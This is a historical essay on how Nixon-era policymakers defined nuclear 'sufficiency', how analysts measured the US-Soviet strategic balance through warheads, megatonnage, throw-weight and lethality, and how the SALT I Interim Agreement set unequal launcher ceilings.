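Any deal on roughly equal terms also needed an American president willing to give up a lead, and in the autumn of 1968 Richard Nixon sounded unwilling. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The New Missile Gap* (1968), he held that a halt in the arms race would be desirable, but that the United States could not bargain until it had re-established its superiority. In a radio speech on 24 October he warned of a "gravely serious security gap".

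Nixon was right that the American lead in ICBMs was disappearing, but much of his other evidence was poor. Time (1968) pointed out that the 50 per cent lead in ICBMs he credited to Eisenhower had been ten missiles to the Soviet Union's five. To claim that the Soviet Union was now 50 per cent ahead in bombers, he counted some 700 medium-range aircraft that could not fly to the United States and back without refuelling in the air. He also left out submarine-launched missiles, in which the United States was far ahead.

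Three months later, a week into Nixon's presidency, a reporter asked him what superiority meant when each side could already destroy the other. In *The President's News Conference* (Nixon, 1969), he replied that Kissinger's idea of "sufficiency" would meet his own guideline for superiority. He thought sufficiency was a better term than either parity or superiority. Parity does not guarantee peace, he said, because wars tend to start when each side thinks it can win. He also said that superiority puts the other side in an inferior position and gives "great impetus to its own arms race".

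The Department of State's *A Study of US-Soviet Military Relationships 1957-1976* (December 1967) had recommended the same wording to the Johnson administration, advising it to speak of a sufficient deterrent rather than of superiority or parity. The government could then deny both that it was speeding up the arms race and that it was neglecting security. The wording also let Nixon drop his campaign demand without conceding that the Soviet Union was an equal.

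The new president had predicted during his campaign that the two countries would soon have the same number of missiles. Rough Soviet parity can therefore hardly have surprised him, although the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official documents calls it "surprising news." In office, he learned how little he could do about it.

### The review

In January 1969 Nixon ordered a review of the whole American military posture, known as NSSM 3 and chaired by David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense. In *National Security Study Memorandum 3*, Kissinger asked for a wide range of strategies and budgets. He later wrote that he had wanted "reasoned criteria" for defending military programmes in public. In February Nixon moved up the deadline for the part on strategic weapons and asked how Soviet leaders saw the balance (White House, *National Security Study Memorandum 24*, 1969).

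The National Security Council discussed five options on 19 February: "dominance", improving the existing balance, maintaining it, building a force purely for deterrence, and "minor deterrence", which the note-taker recorded as "fashionable at MIT and Harvard". Nixon asked his officials to leave out minor deterrence. Packard dismissed dominance as "damn near impossible", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting*.

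### Four tests of sufficiency

On 24 June 1969 Nixon approved a definition of sufficiency for planning purposes, in a decision known as NSDM 16. The National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969) sets out four requirements.

The United States had to be confident that enough of its weapons would survive an all-out surprise attack to deter one. This required protected silos, submarines at sea and bombers on alert, and possibly ABMs to defend the silos. In a May 1969 study that drew on Packard's review, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that American forces could kill 43 per cent of the Soviet population in retaliation. Land-based missiles, submarines and bombers could each kill at least 29 per cent on their own. But nobody could calculate how much damage it took to deter the Politburo, and the agency conceded that deterrence could not be measured "in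 any definitive sense".

The Soviet Union also had to have no incentive to strike first in a crisis. That depended less on how many weapons the United States had than on how many a first strike could destroy. The 1969 study estimated that a war in 1970 would kill 120 million people in the Soviet Union if Moscow struck first and 100 million if Washington did, so Moscow had nothing to gain by going first. Officials who used this comparison as a test had to assume that leaders would calculate calmly. The requirement gave the United States a reason for restraint, because the study warned that forces built to limit American losses could look like preparations for a first strike and tempt Moscow to attack early.

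The third requirement, which came closest to parity, was that the Soviet Union must not be able to cause "significantly more" deaths and industrial damage than it would suffer. Because this compared destruction rather than weapons, Soviet shelters or missile defences could have upset the balance without a single new Soviet missile, and the United States would then have needed more warheads or defences of its own. Nixon's order did not define "significantly". On the 1970 estimates, the United States would lose 20 million fewer people than the Soviet Union if the Soviet Union struck first, but 10 million more if the United States did. The White House's *Verification Panel Meeting October 31 1969* (1969) records Packard's objection that the calculation did not match the actual American war plan, and his doubt that it included every relevant factor.

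Finally, the United States had to deploy defences that would keep the damage from a small attack or an accidental launch low. This meant ABMs covering the whole country, mainly against China. Engineers could test interceptors against dummy warheads, but nobody knew what a future Chinese missile would carry, and Packard had told the council in February that decoys and similar devices would defeat the planned system. This defence requirement was the only one the United States clearly failed to meet in 1969, when it had no ABMs in service. Three years later, the ABM Treaty banned nationwide ABM defences.

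None of the four criteria required the United States to have more launchers than the Soviet Union. They also left out one of the American objectives listed by the disarmament agency, to come out of a nuclear war with an overall advantage. An American negotiator could therefore accept equal numbers, or even a Soviet lead in some weapons, and still say that he was following the president's policy. Kissinger advised Nixon that endorsing the criteria would establish "clear guidelines" for SALT, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* for 18 June. But Nixon adopted them only "pending further studies", and the order for one such study, *U.S. Strategic Capabilities*, included the question of what changes to the criteria should be considered.

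Packard, who had chaired the review, gave the best-known verdict on sufficiency. Asked what the president's term meant, he called it "a good word to use in a speech" and said that otherwise it didn't mean "a God-damned thing". Lang (1969), in a letter to The New York Review of Books, traced the remark to a newspaper of 18 June, the day the council met to discuss the criteria.

As a restraint on American weapons, "sufficiency" meant about as little as Packard said. Krepon (2013) describes the standard as "no barrier to strategic modernization programs", and an official could have justified almost any weapon under one of the four headings. Some critics at the time even thought Nixon had raised the requirement. Paul Warnke and Leslie Gelb, two former Pentagon officials, described sufficiency in the Congressional Record in 1970 as "broader" than the old standard of an assured second strike. But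 under the new standard, a Soviet lead in missiles was no longer proof that the United States needed more of them.

### Why not build more missiles?

The disarmament agency's study estimated that in 1969 the Soviet Union had 228 to 290 more ICBM launchers and 208 to 256 more submarine launchers under construction. The United States was considering a new bomber, ICBM and submarine missile system, but had nothing under way that could match this construction for years.

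The main American offensive programme was the MIRV. The State Department expected MIRVs to raise the American total from about 4,000 warheads in 1967 to 8,000 in 1976, on much the same number of missiles. The Pentagon did not want to bargain that increase away. In the June meeting, Packard opposed a MIRV ban in his briefing because it would limit the targets American missiles could hit, and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected even to a one-year pause in testing. So Washington was coming to accept equality in launchers while planning to double its warheads, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superiority altogether.

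The cost of the Vietnam War, a common explanation for American restraint, explains less about missiles than about the rest of the armed forces. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, Wheeler complained to Johnson's last defence secretary, Clark Clifford, that the war was taking men and equipment from other theatres, but he was referring to general purpose forces. Strategic weapons took a modest share of the budget, and Packard told the council in February that spending 20 per cent more on them "isn't that much". A worsening economy did hurt Nixon's defence plans later in his first term.

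Politics constrained Nixon more than money did. The Vietnam War had turned many people against military spending, and in early 1969 he worried that critics would treat his ABM decision as a victory for the military-industrial complex. Two years later he was still struggling to save Safeguard. Garrity and Mahan describe how he called in leading senators, including Mike Mansfield and John McClellan, and asked that Congress not undercut him during the talks by opposing the system. He had little chance of getting several hundred extra ICBMs when he had to plead for a system he had already announced.

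Many officials also doubted that more missiles would do any good. In early 1965, the State Department estimated that Soviet retaliation would kill 25 to 35 million Americans. By the end of 1967 the figure was 80 to 100 million, although the Soviet Union still had only two-thirds as many ICBMs as the United States. The American lead had lost most of its military value well before it disappeared. The United States could regain that value only by destroying Soviet missiles before launch or stopping them in flight, and Packard told the council that it could do neither. Soviet submarines would survive an attack, and the Soviet Union could overwhelm city defences cheaply by adding warheads.

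### What Nixon and Kissinger said in private

Nixon gave the fullest public account of the doctrine in his foreign policy report of February 1971, which the University of Groningen reprints as *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*. In a narrow military sense, sufficiency meant enough force to deter an attack. In a political sense, which no computer could test, it meant forces "adequate to prevent us and our allies from being coerced" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

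He was less high-minded when he discussed the draft with his advisers that month. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting* on the report, he said it would be best to speak about the subject often because of the "pathetic idealism on arms control in this country", and added that "cosmetics have a lot to do with how people see this".

Nixon still found superiority attractive. In February 1969 Wheeler said he would favour an ABM system that gave the United States a first-strike capability, if one were feasible, even if it was destabilising. Nixon replied, "Wouldn't bother me either." In the same exchange he called the nuclear umbrella over NATO "a lot of crap", apparently because he thought the United States could no longer credibly offer it. But by June he was asking how anyone could talk of a Soviet first strike if American forces could still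 destroy 30 per cent of the target in reply. He also told his advisers to forget about payload, because "enough is enough". Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, disagreed, saying the Soviet advantage in throw-weight would matter in the long run.

The White House recordings of early 1971 are gloomier. Kissinger called the Soviet deployments "scary". He thought the heavy ICBMs pointed towards a first-strike capability that the United States could not counter in time, and that Moscow would gain enormous psychological leverage during Nixon's second term. Nixon expected the country to swing hard to the right if the Soviet Union seemed to be pulling ahead, which would force him into a new build-up. Kissinger was negotiating secretly with Dobrynin at the time and had some reason to stress the consequences of failure. But he was talking to the president, whom he did not need to reassure, and he feared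 a Soviet advantage that the public doctrine implied the United States could live with.

Both men also questioned at times whether arms control was worth much in itself. Nixon said of SALT, "In terms of our public relations, we can use something like this," though he insisted he would not do anything wrong for the sake of public relations. Later he told his chief of staff that SALT was "enormously important". The minutes and recordings suggest that he accepted parity reluctantly, because he would have liked superiority but did not think he could get it. An agreement offered a way to stop Soviet construction that he could not match.

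### Could the United States have stayed ahead?

Some Americans thought the lead was worth keeping. In July 1967 a group of retired admirals and generals warned of what the press comment *Head 'Em Off at 'the Gap'* (1967) called a "megatonnage gap". Inside the government, the case for dominance rested largely on Europe. The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend its allies, and officials told the council in February 1969 that the country had been in a position to strike first in 1962 but no longer was. The State Department had already reported that Europeans were losing confidence in the promise. It worried that doubtful allies might want their own nuclear weapons, and that a more confident Soviet Union would intervene more readily in the Middle East or Africa.

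The counterargument was that more launchers would not solve these problems. Europeans doubted America's promise to defend them because Soviet missiles could now destroy American cities, and having 1,500 American ICBMs instead of 1,054 would not change that. Seeking a first-strike capability would "merely raise the ante", in the words of the disarmament agency's study, because the other side could always respond.

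This is a better reply to the case for a usable nuclear advantage than to the case for a visible one. Washington had chosen to stop expanding its ICBM force, and Packard's remark about the budget suggests that the country could have afforded more missiles. State Department officials thought that perceptions of the balance probably mattered more in international relations than the balance itself. If so, a lead in missiles might have been worth something even if it was useless in war. But keeping that lead would have meant outbuilding a country that was still adding ICBMs quickly, with no assurance that it would ever give up, and persuading Congress to pay for missiles mainly for their effect on perceptions. By the time of Watergate, conservatives were accusing Nixon of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles, much as he had accused the Democrats in 1968.

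## How was the nuclear balance measured?

By the mid-1970s, whether the United States and the Soviet Union had parity depended on the measure. The Soviet Union had more missiles, and bigger ones, but the United States could deliver more warheads and aim them better. Conservatives who accused Nixon of letting the Soviet Union get ahead were therefore right about missiles but wrong about warheads. The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976), which compares the two forces year by year from 1965, shows the United States leading on every simple measure at the start. By the end of the period each country led on several, and the analysts found it "increasingly difficult to determine which country holds a strategic advantage".

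### What each measure counts

The simplest measure is the number of strategic delivery vehicles, or launchers, which shows how many missiles and aircraft a country could send. Analysts could count silos and submarines in satellite images, so launchers were also the easiest thing to limit in a treaty.

Once missiles carried MIRVs, only the number of warheads showed how many separate targets a country could attack. Counting warheads still required rules. The American Polaris A-3 missile released several warheads that all fell on the same target, so the CIA counted them as one. Bombs on aircraft raised another problem, because a single interceptor could destroy a bomber and everything it carried.

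Throw-weight is the weight a missile can carry towards its targets: the warheads, any decoys, and the "bus" that releases the warheads one by one. It measures potential, because the owner of a missile with a large throw-weight and a single warhead could later replace that warhead with many smaller ones. Bombers have no throw-weight, so some analysts added the weight of their bombs instead.

Total megatonnage is the explosive energy of all the warheads together, where one megaton equals a million tons of TNT. It exaggerates the value of big warheads. A blast spreads upwards and downwards as well as outwards, so a warhead with eight times the energy destroys only about four times the area. Analysts corrected for this with equivalent megatonnage (EMT):

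EMT = N × Y^(2/3)

Equivalent megatonnage is N × Y^(2/3), where N is the number of warheads and Y is the yield of each in megatons. It indicates how large an area of unprotected targets, such as cities and industry, a force could destroy. One 8-megaton warhead scores 4, and eight 1-megaton warheads score 8. The CIA discounted large warheads further, using the square root for yields above one megaton, because a very large explosion over a city wastes much of its power on the surrounding countryside.

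None of these measures shows whether a force could destroy missiles in their silos. A silo is small and strong, so a warhead has to land close to it. Analysts expressed accuracy as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads should fall. They then divided EMT by its square:

K = N × Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Halving the miss distance quadruples K. Getting the same gain from yield alone would take a warhead eight times as powerful, which is why American engineers worked so hard on guidance.

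Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, thought the right measure depended on the target. He used equivalent megatonnage for large unprotected areas, the number of warheads for small unprotected targets, and the probability of a kill, which depends on lethality (K), for silos. If he was right, a president could not judge which side was ahead from any single total.

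### The balance on paper

The first table shows the balance around the time of SALT I. The delivery vehicle figures are the ones American officials used in the autumn of 1972, according to the U.S. Department of Defense history. The warhead and megaton figures are the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's estimates for mid-1969. The last column shows who led by about 1972, based mostly on CIA evidence. A dash means that the table gives only the leader.

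| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Leader by about 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles (1972) | about 2,200 | about 2,500 | Soviet Union |
| Warheads (1969) | 4,206 | 1,505 | United States |
| Total megatons (1969) | 5,826 | 7,372 | Soviet Union |
| Equivalent megatons (1969) | 4,528 | 2,835 | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw-weight | – | – | Soviet Union, by a wide margin |
| Missile throw-weight plus bomber payload | – | – | roughly even |
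| Ability to destroy silos (K) | – | – | United States |

The Soviet lead in equivalent megatons was new. The United States had been well ahead in 1969, but bombers carried more than 60 per cent of its warheads and megatons. Not counting bombers, the Soviet Union already led that year, by about 2,350 equivalent megatons to 1,810.

Leitenberg complained that Western publications often left out bombers. The 1976–77 *Military Balance*, from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, omitted American bombers from its comparison of equivalent megatonnage because they could carry various weapons. Leitenberg thought even the lowest plausible figure would have been better than zero, since bombers carried half of all American yield. He made the same objection to a 1978 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which compared the two forces on 41 measures but included bomber payload in only two.

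The measured balance also depended on which weapons counted as strategic. The 1969 figures exclude American carrier aircraft that could have struck the Soviet Union, and 673 Soviet launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that adding the main Soviet weapons it had excluded would leave the United States only slightly ahead in equivalent megatons. The United States would still have had more warheads that could reach the other superpower.

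By the late 1970s MIRVs had made the measures diverge further. The American figures below are for 1977 and come from the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978). The Soviet figures come from a paper Friel wrote before SALT II was finished. The paper was posted online in 2012.

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Leader in the late 1970s |
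|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 2,100 | more than 2,500 | Soviet Union |
| Warheads | 9,854 | more than 5,000 | United States |
| Total megatons | 3,179 | – | Soviet Union |
| Equivalent megatons | 3,780 | – | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw-weight | – | – | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw-weight plus bomber payload | – | – | roughly even |
| Ability to destroy silos (K) | – | – | United States |

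Between the two tables, the United States more than doubled its warheads while its total megatonnage fell by almost half. Critics and defenders could therefore both cite accurate figures, using megatonnage as proof of American decline or warheads as proof of American strength.

The Congressional Budget Office projected that by 1985 the Soviet Union would still lead in megatons, by about 10,100 to 3,300, and in equivalent megatons, by 8,600 to 4,600. The United States would still lead in warheads, by 13,900 to 8,300.

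In these tables, each side is ahead on some measures, which is about what rough parity would look like between forces this different. But that doesn't prove parity existed, because a country could lead on five measures and still be worse off if the sixth was the one that mattered in a war or a crisis. The arguments of the 1970s were mostly about which measure mattered.

### One SS-9 against one Minuteman III

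Comparing two missiles shows how much depends on the choice of measure. The SS-9, the heavy Soviet ICBM of the late 1960s, was about 32 metres long. The American Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970 as the first ICBM with MIRVs, was about 18 metres long and carried three warheads of 0.17 megatons each.

The SS-9's yield is less certain. A common estimate was a single 20-megaton warhead, but *The Soviet Approach to Strategic Superiority* (Selden 1978), a research paper by an American army captain, gives 25 megatons. The table uses 20. Its miss distances come from the Congressional Budget Office and are at best half a nautical mile for the SS-9 and 700 feet for the Minuteman III.

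| Measure | One SS-9 | One Minuteman III |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 1 | 3 |
| Total megatons | 20 | 0.51 |
| Equivalent megatons | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| K (yield in megatons, distance in nautical miles) | 29 | 69 |

In megatons the SS-9 is ahead by about 39 to 1. Equivalent megatonnage reduces that to 8 to 1, since 20^(2/3) is 7.4 and three times 0.17^(2/3) is 0.9. (The CIA's square-root rule would cut the SS-9's score to 4.5 and its lead to about 5 to 1, while a 25-megaton warhead would raise the score under the ordinary formula to 8.5.)

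Including accuracy reverses the result and puts the Minuteman III ahead. With a miss distance of 0.5 nautical miles, the SS-9 has a K of 7.4 divided by 0.5 squared, or 29. With a miss distance of 700 feet, or 0.115 nautical miles, the Minuteman III has a K of 0.9 divided by 0.115 squared, or 69. The Congressional Budget Office thought the SS-9's miss distance might be as much as a nautical mile, which would reduce its K to 7.

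Leitenberg's figures convert these scores into odds. A warhead needs a K of 21 for a 50 per cent chance of destroying a silo that can withstand 1,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, and a K of 37 for a 70 per cent chance. The SS-9 would therefore have had about a 60 per cent chance of destroying one such silo. Each Minuteman warhead, with a K of 23, would have had slightly better than even odds against a separate silo, so the three together would probably have destroyed one or two. These odds assume that every missile works.

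This reversal depends, however, on how accurate the Minuteman III was. The Congressional Budget Office was inconsistent about the American figure of 700 feet. A note to its 1977 figures tied that distance to an improved warhead not yet in service, but its projection for the mid-1980s gave 700 feet for the existing warhead and 600 for the improved one. If the Minuteman III missed by more than about 1,070 feet, the SS-9 at its best would again rank higher. Selden described an improvement to 600 feet as a gain of roughly 50 per cent, which suggests that the earlier missile missed by between 900 and 1,200 feet. Either missile could therefore have ranked higher in the early 1970s, and nobody could be sure which did. Each country had tested its missiles on only a few familiar routes, and never on the Arctic route they would take in a war.

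### Nitze's case for throw-weight

Most of the SS-9's disadvantage against silos came from having a single, inaccurate warhead. Both defects were temporary, because Soviet engineers could improve the guidance and divide the payload. American engineers, however, could not fit an SS-9's payload on a Minuteman. Paul Nitze, who had been a senior Pentagon official under Johnson and represented the Defense Department at the SALT talks, based his case on this difference.

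According to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze warned Nixon a week before the talks opened in November 1969 that if the United States gave up MIRVs, the Soviet Union might have a 3-to-1 advantage in throw-weight. If neither side gave them up, he expected the Soviet Union to catch up and then put more warheads on its bigger missiles. Congress was unlikely to pay for bigger American missiles, an obstacle Soviet leaders did not face.

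Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defences, took up the same concern. His aide Richard Perle had interned for Nitze in 1969, during the campaign to save the Safeguard missile defence. James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973, shared the concern. In August 1974 Kissinger suggested letting Moscow have more launchers in return for an American lead in launchers with MIRVs. Schlesinger replied that "MIRV's are a lot of crap" unless the missiles also had accuracy and throw-weight. He pointed out that the Poseidon submarine missile had many warheads, but they were too small and inaccurate to destroy a silo.

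Events soon supported the first half of Nitze's argument. From 1975 the Soviet Union replaced its SS-9s with the SS-18, which could carry eight to ten warheads. Friel put the throw-weights of the main new Soviet missiles at 7,000 pounds and 15,000 to 20,000 pounds, three and a half to ten times the Minuteman's. The Congressional Budget Office projected that the Soviet Union would have 6,654 ICBM warheads by 1985 against 2,154 American ones, almost exactly Nitze's ratio of 3 to 1.

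With eight warheads each, 264 SS-18s could aim two warheads at every American ICBM silo, and the Soviet Union was expected to have 308 of the missiles. Throw-weight in 1969, unlike the warhead count that year, was therefore a good guide to the number of warheads ten or fifteen years later.

Throw-weight was also easier to check than accuracy. Soon after Nixon's resignation, Nitze acknowledged in *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism* that neither country could verify the accuracy of the other's missiles. But satellites could give some idea of a missile's size, which limits its throw-weight. In 1969 he had proposed allowing each side 500 ICBM launchers, with no missile larger than 50 cubic metres. In the later essay he imagined an agreement to scrap every existing ICBM and build thousands of tiny ones with a throw-weight of no more than 200 pounds, though he did not think Moscow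 would agree. No missile that small could destroy more than one silo. Since some missiles always fail, an attacker would use up more missiles than it destroyed, so neither side would gain by striking first.

The second half of his argument was about what the warheads could do. *The Nitze Scenario*, a later chapter of the biography, describes the case he published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976. He believed Soviet missiles were becoming able to destroy the American ICBMs in their silos, while civil defence limited the damage from American submarines and bombers. Leitenberg sets out the rest of the reasoning. A president who had lost his ICBMs would still have submarine missiles, but these were accurate enough only for cities and other soft targets. If he used them on Soviet cities, the Soviet Union could use the missiles it had held back to destroy American ones. He might therefore do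 nothing, and if both governments could foresee this, the Soviet Union could win concessions in a crisis without firing anything.

### The replies

Defenders of SALT pointed to the American lead in warhead numbers and accuracy. The number of warheads determined how many targets the United States could attack, and accuracy determined what those warheads could destroy, while throw-weight by itself determined neither. The CIA reported a view that additional throw-weight was unnecessary beyond some level. The Soviet advantage in throw-weight also resulted partly from an American choice. Until 1966 the American Titan II could deliver about twice the yield of any Soviet ICBM, but from 1963 the United States had built up its force with the smaller, cheaper and more accurate Minuteman.

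Officials in Nitze's own department, the Pentagon, provided some of the best evidence against relying on throw-weight. In 1972 they argued that limits on throw-weight would not protect the Minuteman force without limits on accuracy, because a missile with good enough guidance would no longer need a high-yield warhead or, eventually, a large throw-weight.

Calculations by the Congressional Budget Office show how much the damage from an attack depended on accuracy, even when throw-weight stayed the same. The office modelled an attack by 264 SS-18s on all 1,054 American ICBM silos. It assumed that two warheads would be aimed at each silo but only one would explode there, because the first explosion would probably destroy the second warhead. With a miss distance of 1,500 feet, the attack would destroy about 40 per cent of the American missiles. At 1,200 feet it would destroy about 55 per cent.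 An attack with future missiles that had the same payload and yield but a miss distance of 600 feet would destroy more than 90 per cent.

Even the last of these attacks would have been a gamble. The Congressional Budget Office estimated a 5 per cent chance that about 250 American ICBMs, each with one to three warheads, would survive it. Some in the American armed forces also doubted the danger. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered an SS-9 first strike on the Minuteman force "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the Air Force thought the threat was grossly exaggerated.

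The most important reply was that ICBMs were only part of the American force. In 1977 submarines carried about half of American warheads, and bombers carried about half of the equivalent megatonnage. Submarines at sea and bombers on alert would probably survive an attack. The useful measure for deterrence was therefore the force that would remain after a first strike, which none of the totals in the tables shows. Richard Garwin, Paul Warnke, McGeorge Bundy and others added that no Soviet leader could count on an American president to do nothing after an attack that killed millions of Americans.

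This was a stronger argument about war than about politics. Nitze's scenario required Soviet planners to rely on untested missile accuracy, near-perfect timing and American restraint, and it is hard to believe they would have. But Nitze could reply that the outcome of a crisis depends on what leaders fear, and that American leaders might back down for fear of an attack that Soviet leaders would never have dared to launch. Counting surviving warheads could not rule that out. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how the perceived danger to the ICBMs helped persuade the United States to seek land-based missiles that could survive an attack and then strike Soviet silos. The throw-weight gap therefore affected American policy whether or not the Soviet Union could have exploited it.

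### Kissinger's question

Kissinger lost patience with the argument in Moscow in 1974 and asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He wanted to know what it meant politically, militarily or operationally when both sides had so many weapons, and what anyone could do with it. Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control* quotes the remark.

Nitze answered with another question: "Is not inferiority the opposite of superiority?" If superiority was meaningless, he asked, how much inferiority would Kissinger accept, and would a small force like France's be enough? He also objected to the claim that both sides already had more than enough weapons. He said people who made it were counting every weapon in the inventory instead of those that were on alert, would survive an attack and could get through to their targets. He added that the claim described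 the present, while the dangerous period might be five to fifteen years away.

These are fair points against a crude version of Kissinger's view, but they do not show what the Soviet Union could have done with a lead in throw-weight. Nitze's only real answer was nuclear blackmail, which depended on the same doubtful attack on the silos.

Kissinger moved towards Nitze's position. In his memoir *Years of Upheaval* (1982), he attributed the remark to fatigue and exasperation. He also wrote, in a passage that appears in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, that Soviet MIRVs could put American land-based missiles at risk by the early 1980s, and that he had seen SALT II as a chance to postpone the danger. In 1979 he told the Senate that SALT did not seem to have slowed the Soviet Union down and "in some sense may have accelerated" the competition (quoted in Pietrzyk, *The Decline of Arms Control*, 1986).

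His testimony that year also dealt with throw-weight. Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus* reported that he called it an inequity for SALT II to allow the Soviet Union 308 SS-18s while barring the United States from building similar missiles. He suggested that the Soviet Union could give up its heavy missiles, or that the United States could be allowed to match them or to have more of some other weapon in compensation. Time noted the irony that Kissinger himself had negotiated the agreements that produced the Soviet monopoly, SALT I and the 1974 guidelines for SALT II.

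## How did SALT I make unequal ceilings acceptable?

The Soviet monopoly on heavy missiles followed from how negotiators set the limits in the Interim Agreement of 1972. They froze missile launchers at about the levels each country had already built or begun, and by then the Soviet Union had far more. The ceiling was 1,710 launchers for the United States and nearly 2,360 for the Soviet Union. Nixon signed the agreement in May and Congress approved it in September.

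### The ceilings

The *Interim Agreement* (1972; full text from the Federation of American Scientists) sets no number for ICBMs. Each side promises only not to start building new fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, and an attached statement allows both to finish those already under construction. By the American count, that meant 1,054 launchers for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union.

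A protocol set explicit submarine limits, allowing the United States up to 710 SLBM launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. (The Pentagon's official history gives the American figure as 744, but the protocol Nixon and Brezhnev signed has 710.) Each country started from a lower level and could exceed it only by retiring an equal number of old launchers, either ICBMs deployed before 1964 or missiles on older submarines. It had to begin dismantling the old launchers when the replacement submarine started sea trials.

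| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Old ICBM launchers it could trade in | 54 | 209 |
| SLBM launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |
| Total missile launchers before any trade | 1,710 | 2,358 |

In March 1973, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave senators the breakdown by missile type. *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence* (Seik, 1973) reprinted his testimony for NATO officials. His figures show that each side could trade land-based missiles for submarine-based ones without raising its total. If the United States scrapped its 54 Titan IIs and put 54 more missiles on submarines, it would still have 1,710. If the Soviet Union gave up its 209 oldest ICBMs and one old submarine launcher, it could have 1,409 ICBMs and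 950 SLBMs, or 2,359 in all.

In practice the rule helped Moscow much more, because it was building submarines quickly while the United States would have no new submarine until 1978. But Washington also gained something, because the old Soviet ICBMs were large and poorly protected, so they were most useful in a first strike.

The two sides disputed even the Soviet starting level. Moorer said American analysts had counted 42 modern Soviet submarines afloat or under construction, while Moscow claimed 48 by including sections that its yards were still assembling elsewhere. Forty-two submarines would have carried no more than about 670 missiles. The agreed starting level allowed 710 on modern submarines and another 30 on older ones, so Washington had accepted much of the Soviet claim.

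### What the negotiators left out

The limits applied almost entirely to launchers. In *Reflections The SALT Process*, a senator who reviewed the agreement during the SALT II talks joked that a silo is just a hole someone might fall into, and that the missiles are the real weapons.

SALT I left out heavy bombers, which favoured the United States. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared by Kissinger's office for the Moscow summit, lists about 450 American B-52s and some 190 Soviet heavy bombers. Adding these to the missile launchers reduces the Soviet lead from 38 per cent to about 18 per cent. The Air Force was also equipping 280 of the B-52s to carry up to 20 short-range missiles each, which made an American bomber worth much more than one launcher.

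The lack of any limit on warheads favoured the United States even more, at least at first. MIRVs were about to raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from roughly 1,100 to 2,100. The Navy planned to have 496 Poseidon missiles at sea by 1976, which at ten warheads each would carry nearly 5,000. The Soviet Union had no MIRVs in service. SALT I also did not limit accuracy, another American strength. But apart from some restrictions on silos and heavy missiles, it did not limit throw-weight either, and the Soviet Union had the advantage there.

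American and Soviet negotiators had discussed a MIRV ban in 1970. The United States wanted to prohibit testing and deployment, with on-site inspection. The Soviet Union proposed to prohibit production and deployment, without inspection, but to allow testing, which would have let its engineers catch up. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, explained in an interview published by the National Security Archive that a ban was difficult for the Soviets because the Americans had finished their tests and could have deployed MIRVs at once if it broke down, while the Soviets could not.

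A MIRV ban would therefore have kept the Soviet Union behind, much as the 1964 freeze would have. Garthoff still thought that a simple ban on tests, which the United States could have checked from outside, might have had a chance. He thought the demand for inspections made a Soviet refusal virtually certain. Soviet negotiators later led him to believe that Moscow had never made up its mind. Because Washington did not make its best offer, nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted inferiority in MIRVs in return for stopping the American programme.

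SALT I also did not limit British and French nuclear forces or American forward-based systems, the aircraft and missiles stationed near the Soviet Union. Both omissions favoured the West. In return, the Soviet Union did not have to count its medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe.

### One set of numbers, two explanations

American officials saw the higher Soviet ceilings as compensation for America's lead in technology. According to the U.S. Department of Defense history, the extra Soviet launchers offset the American lead in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy, leaving the two arsenals roughly equivalent.

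Moscow gave a different explanation. On 17 May 1972 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, declared that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. The American fleet had 41 submarines with 656 launchers, so this left room for nine allied submarines with 144. If the allies went beyond the submarines they already had or were building, the Soviet Union would claim the right to build more too. He added that the submarine limits "only partially" made up for the strategic imbalance in where the two countries deployed their submarines. American submarines could use bases in Scotland and Spain, while the Soviet Union had no comparable bases near the United States.

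Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, replied a week later that Washington did not accept these arguments. On 26 May, the day of the signing, both men repeated their positions.

The two governments agreed on unequal ceilings without agreeing on why they were unequal. Each could tell its own generals that the other side had given something up in return for any advantage it received. If they had needed to agree on how many submarines a base in Scotland was worth, or how many warheads offset an SS-9, they would probably still have been negotiating in 1973. But without a shared explanation, Moscow could demand further compensation in the next round, and American critics could read the unequal ceilings as a plain concession.

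### The word "strategic"

Semenov's statement was left over from a dispute that had held up the talks for more than a year. According to FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a copy of the State Department's account, Soviet negotiators wanted "strategic" to mean any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. An American fighter-bomber in West Germany would have counted because it could reach the Soviet Union, but a Soviet missile aimed at West Germany would not have, because it could not reach the United States.

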